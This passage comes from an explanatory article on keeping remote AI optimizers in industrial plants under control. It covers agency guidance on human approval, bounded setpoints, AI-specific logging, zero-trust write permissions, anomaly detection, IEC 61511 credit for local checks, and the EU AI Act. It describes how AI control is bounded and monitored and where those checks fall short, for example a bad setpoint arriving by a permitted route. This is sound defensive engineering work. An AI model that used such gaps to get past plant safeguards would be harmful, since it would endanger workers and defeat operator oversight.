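The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays in the AI's response. A passive system only makes recommendations, which a plant can handle through its usual procedure for approving changes. An active system influences control directly, and the agencies warn that its problems can escalate before operators notice them. In the chilled-water plant, an optimizer with a stuck humidity sensor could raise the water temperature three times in 15 minutes, before anyone noticed the damp air.

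The table pairs five of the agencies' recommendations with an invented version for that plant.

| Recommendation | Possible version at the chilled-water plant |
|---|---|
| Set safe operating bounds | The BMS accepts chilled-water setpoints from 5 to 16 °C |
| Define thresholds for returning to non-AI control | The fallback takes over after three refused setpoints in an hour |
| Log AI decisions under a distinct identity | The log lists each setpoint under the optimizer's name, not an operator's |
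| Avoid standing inbound access | The gateway collects setpoints from the cloud, which can't open a connection to the plant |
| Add points where a person can intervene | An operator must approve the setpoint when two humidity sensors disagree |

The agencies provide none of the numbers, nor do they give a test for a setpoint check or a pass mark, such as a maximum miss rate. Their two detailed examples are both about predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts equipment failures. One includes targets such as a 25% cut in downtime, and the other describes a system that can only read plant data, so neither helps an owner decide whether a setpoint check is good enough.

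Universal limits would make little sense, since a safe range for a chiller is useless for a chemical reactor, but the agencies could have described a common test method. They recommend testing AI in stages, first on test equipment, then on realistic systems with real control hardware, and only then in production. An owner could test the local check in the same stages, sending it known-bad setpoints at each one.

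The agencies also want owners to know how many false positives and false negatives to expect from an AI system, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives. The same comparison showed earlier that a check can be wrong in ten of its eleven refusals. The agencies request this comparison only for the AI's results, but owners could also apply it to the local check if the log includes the check's decisions.

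The agencies are firmer about language models, writing that these almost certainly should not make safety decisions in plants. That would rule out relying on a second language model as the only check on a setpoint that could cause a dangerous event.

### Letting setpoints in

The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant without giving the AI system persistent access to the plant's network. A remote optimizer must still return its setpoints. The gateway can, for example, open an outgoing connection every few minutes, collect the latest setpoint and disconnect. NAMUR's NE 178 instead adds a separate, guarded path for requests. Either design gives an intruder fewer ways in, but a bad setpoint from the optimizer can still arrive by the permitted route.

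CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, adds detail on commands. Zero trust means trusting no user or device automatically and designing the network as if an intruder were already inside. In a plant, this includes separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. The optimizer's account could then change the chilled-water setpoint but not the limits the local check applies to it.

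The 2026 guidance generally ranks digital signatures above encryption for messages inside a plant. A signature lets the gateway confirm who sent a setpoint and that nobody altered it on the way. Encryption also hides the contents, but it can add delay, and an expired certificate could stop communication. The agencies recommend both for data that enters or leaves the control network. Neither protects against a faulty optimizer, because a setpoint of 400 °C would be signed in the same way as one of 9 °C.

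The guidance describes two ways to detect suspicious behavior. Specification-based detection defines the range of valid behavior in advance, much like a limit check. Baseline-based detection, like the learned detectors tested on SWaT data, needs a training period that covers every way the plant runs. A detector trained only in summer might flag valid winter setpoints. The agencies also suggest monitoring message timing. If an optimizer sends a setpoint every 15 minutes and two arrive within a minute, someone may be impersonating the optimizer.

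CISA and its partners also recommend separating control systems from safety systems, so that an intruder who reaches one can't disable the other. Safety engineers have long favored this separation for other reasons.

### How much credit a local check earns

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, contains the numbers that the government guidance lacks. Ed Marszal, a longtime member of a committee that works on the standard, explains the relevant clauses in a 2025 podcast from the consultancy Kenexis.

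Engineers first estimate how often something will start a dangerous sequence of events. They then divide that frequency by a risk reduction factor for each protective layer that could stop the sequence:

yearly frequency of the dangerous event = yearly frequency of the cause / (factor 1 × factor 2 × ...)

A protection layer that fails one time in ten when needed has a risk reduction factor of 10. IEC 61511 caps the factor at 10 for a layer in the ordinary control system, however well it performs.

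The cap is low partly because engineers don't have to design the ordinary control system to the standard. Marszal also points out that a backup controller does not make a DCS truly redundant. The backup takes over only if the system detects a fault in the main controller, so an undetected fault can disable both the control loop and the local check.

Many checks should get less than the maximum credit. A check that misses half of all dangerous setpoints has a factor of 2, and the students who followed 43% of wrong diagnoses would have had a factor of about 2.3. To claim any credit, the owner must also document the layer, test it regularly, protect it from tampering and control changes to it. A setpoint limit that anyone can edit at the operator's screen would probably not qualify.

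The standard also limits how many parts of one sequence can rely on the control system. The owner may count two protective layers in that system, or only one if a control-system failure is the cause. Marszal's calculations support this rule. They show that two layers sharing a processor can reach a combined factor of 100 only if they have separate sensors, output devices, and input and output cards, and even then they cannot reach 1,000.

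A bad setpoint from a remote optimizer starts outside the control system but reaches the equipment through it. The cautious choice is to treat it as a failure of the control system and count only one protection layer within that system.

### A worked example with a fired heater

Suppose a heater warms a flammable liquid that a pump pushes through tubes in a firebox. If a tube gets too hot, it can burst and spill the liquid into the fire. Once every ten years, the optimizer sends a setpoint high enough to cause this. The pump also fails once every ten years.

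The local check has the maximum factor of 10. An independent interlock shuts off the fuel when its own sensor detects an overheated tube. The interlock fails one time in 100, so its factor is 100. The table shows how often each cause would lead to a burst tube.

| Protection | Bad setpoint | Pump failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| Local check | Once in 100 years | Once in 10 years |
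| Interlock | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Local check and interlock | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |

If the owner will accept a burst from each cause no more than once in 10,000 years, the local check alone falls short of that target by a factor of 100 for bursts caused by bad setpoints. A check that caught 999 of every 1,000 dangerous setpoints wouldn't close the gap, because the owner could claim only a tenfold risk reduction for it.

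The local check does not protect against pump failure, because in that case the setpoint is not wrong. Marszal describes a common extra layer for this case, in which the control system detects the low flow and turns the burner down to a minimum flame. This layer cuts the frequency of bursts from pump failure by a factor of 10, to once in 10,000 years. It can also avoid a full shutdown, after which staff must clear the firebox of gas and relight the burner.

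The local check also prevents shutdowns by reducing how often a bad setpoint triggers the interlock, from about once in ten years to about once in 100 years.

All these figures assume the layers fail independently. Marszal warns that even separate sensors can fail together, for example when the same dirty liquid plugs both their connections. If the minimum-flame function and the interlock both measured flow through plugged connections, the owner could not simply multiply their factors.

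### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but most remote optimizers will probably not count as high-risk under it. High-risk systems must meet requirements for training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity, among other things. The category includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil refineries and office cooling are not on that list.

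The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component on July 27, 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimization does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The requirements for these supply systems apply from December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, which may include some city water systems, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

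Draft guidelines from the European Commission would narrow the high-risk category further. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the category would cover only organizations that a government has designated as critical entities under a separate EU directive. The same optimizer could therefore be high-risk at a large water utility but not at a small one.

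The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk. It does not class software that optimizes an electricity grid by forecasting demand as high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. By the same reasoning, an optimizer that saves pumping energy would probably be exempt if independent interlocks protect the network from excess pressure. An optimizer that sets the lye dose is a harder case because a wrong dose could injure people. The amended definition does not settle whether a local check that would block the wrong dose is enough to exempt it.

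The local check can itself fall under the Act. A fixed limit in a PLC is unlikely to count as AI, but a learned detector that blocks dangerous setpoints has a protective purpose, so it could be high-risk even if the optimizer is not. The Commission's examples do not clearly separate high-risk detectors from exempt ones. Software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns is high-risk, but similar software is exempt if it only flags anomalies for an operator to check.

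### Should a person approve every setpoint?

CISA and its partners argue for human approval on the grounds that operators understand the context, can catch the AI's errors and stay in practice for emergencies. Approval also directly addresses the danger that a problem will escalate unnoticed, because no setpoint changes until someone agrees. Waiting ten minutes for an operator is a minor drawback when a mistake could burst a heater tube.

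The opposing view is that nobody can properly review 288 setpoints a day, especially since people miss many errors after a long run of good advice. Review also causes delay. If an operator takes ten minutes to approve each setpoint, the optimizer calculates two newer ones in the meantime, so the plant always runs on old results.

The joint guidance allows a compromise, because it recommends limiting AI control without a human in the loop rather than banning it. In its summary, NSA (2025), one of the partner agencies, asks for a person to be involved in "critical decisions". For AI that actively updates control logic, the guidance suggests bringing in a person based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state.

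An owner could treat setpoints the same way. An operator or engineer would approve the bounds in advance, and a single setpoint would need approval only in special cases, such as when two sensors disagree or a chiller is about to start. The choice of bounds would then matter more, because nobody would review a bad setpoint that stayed inside them.
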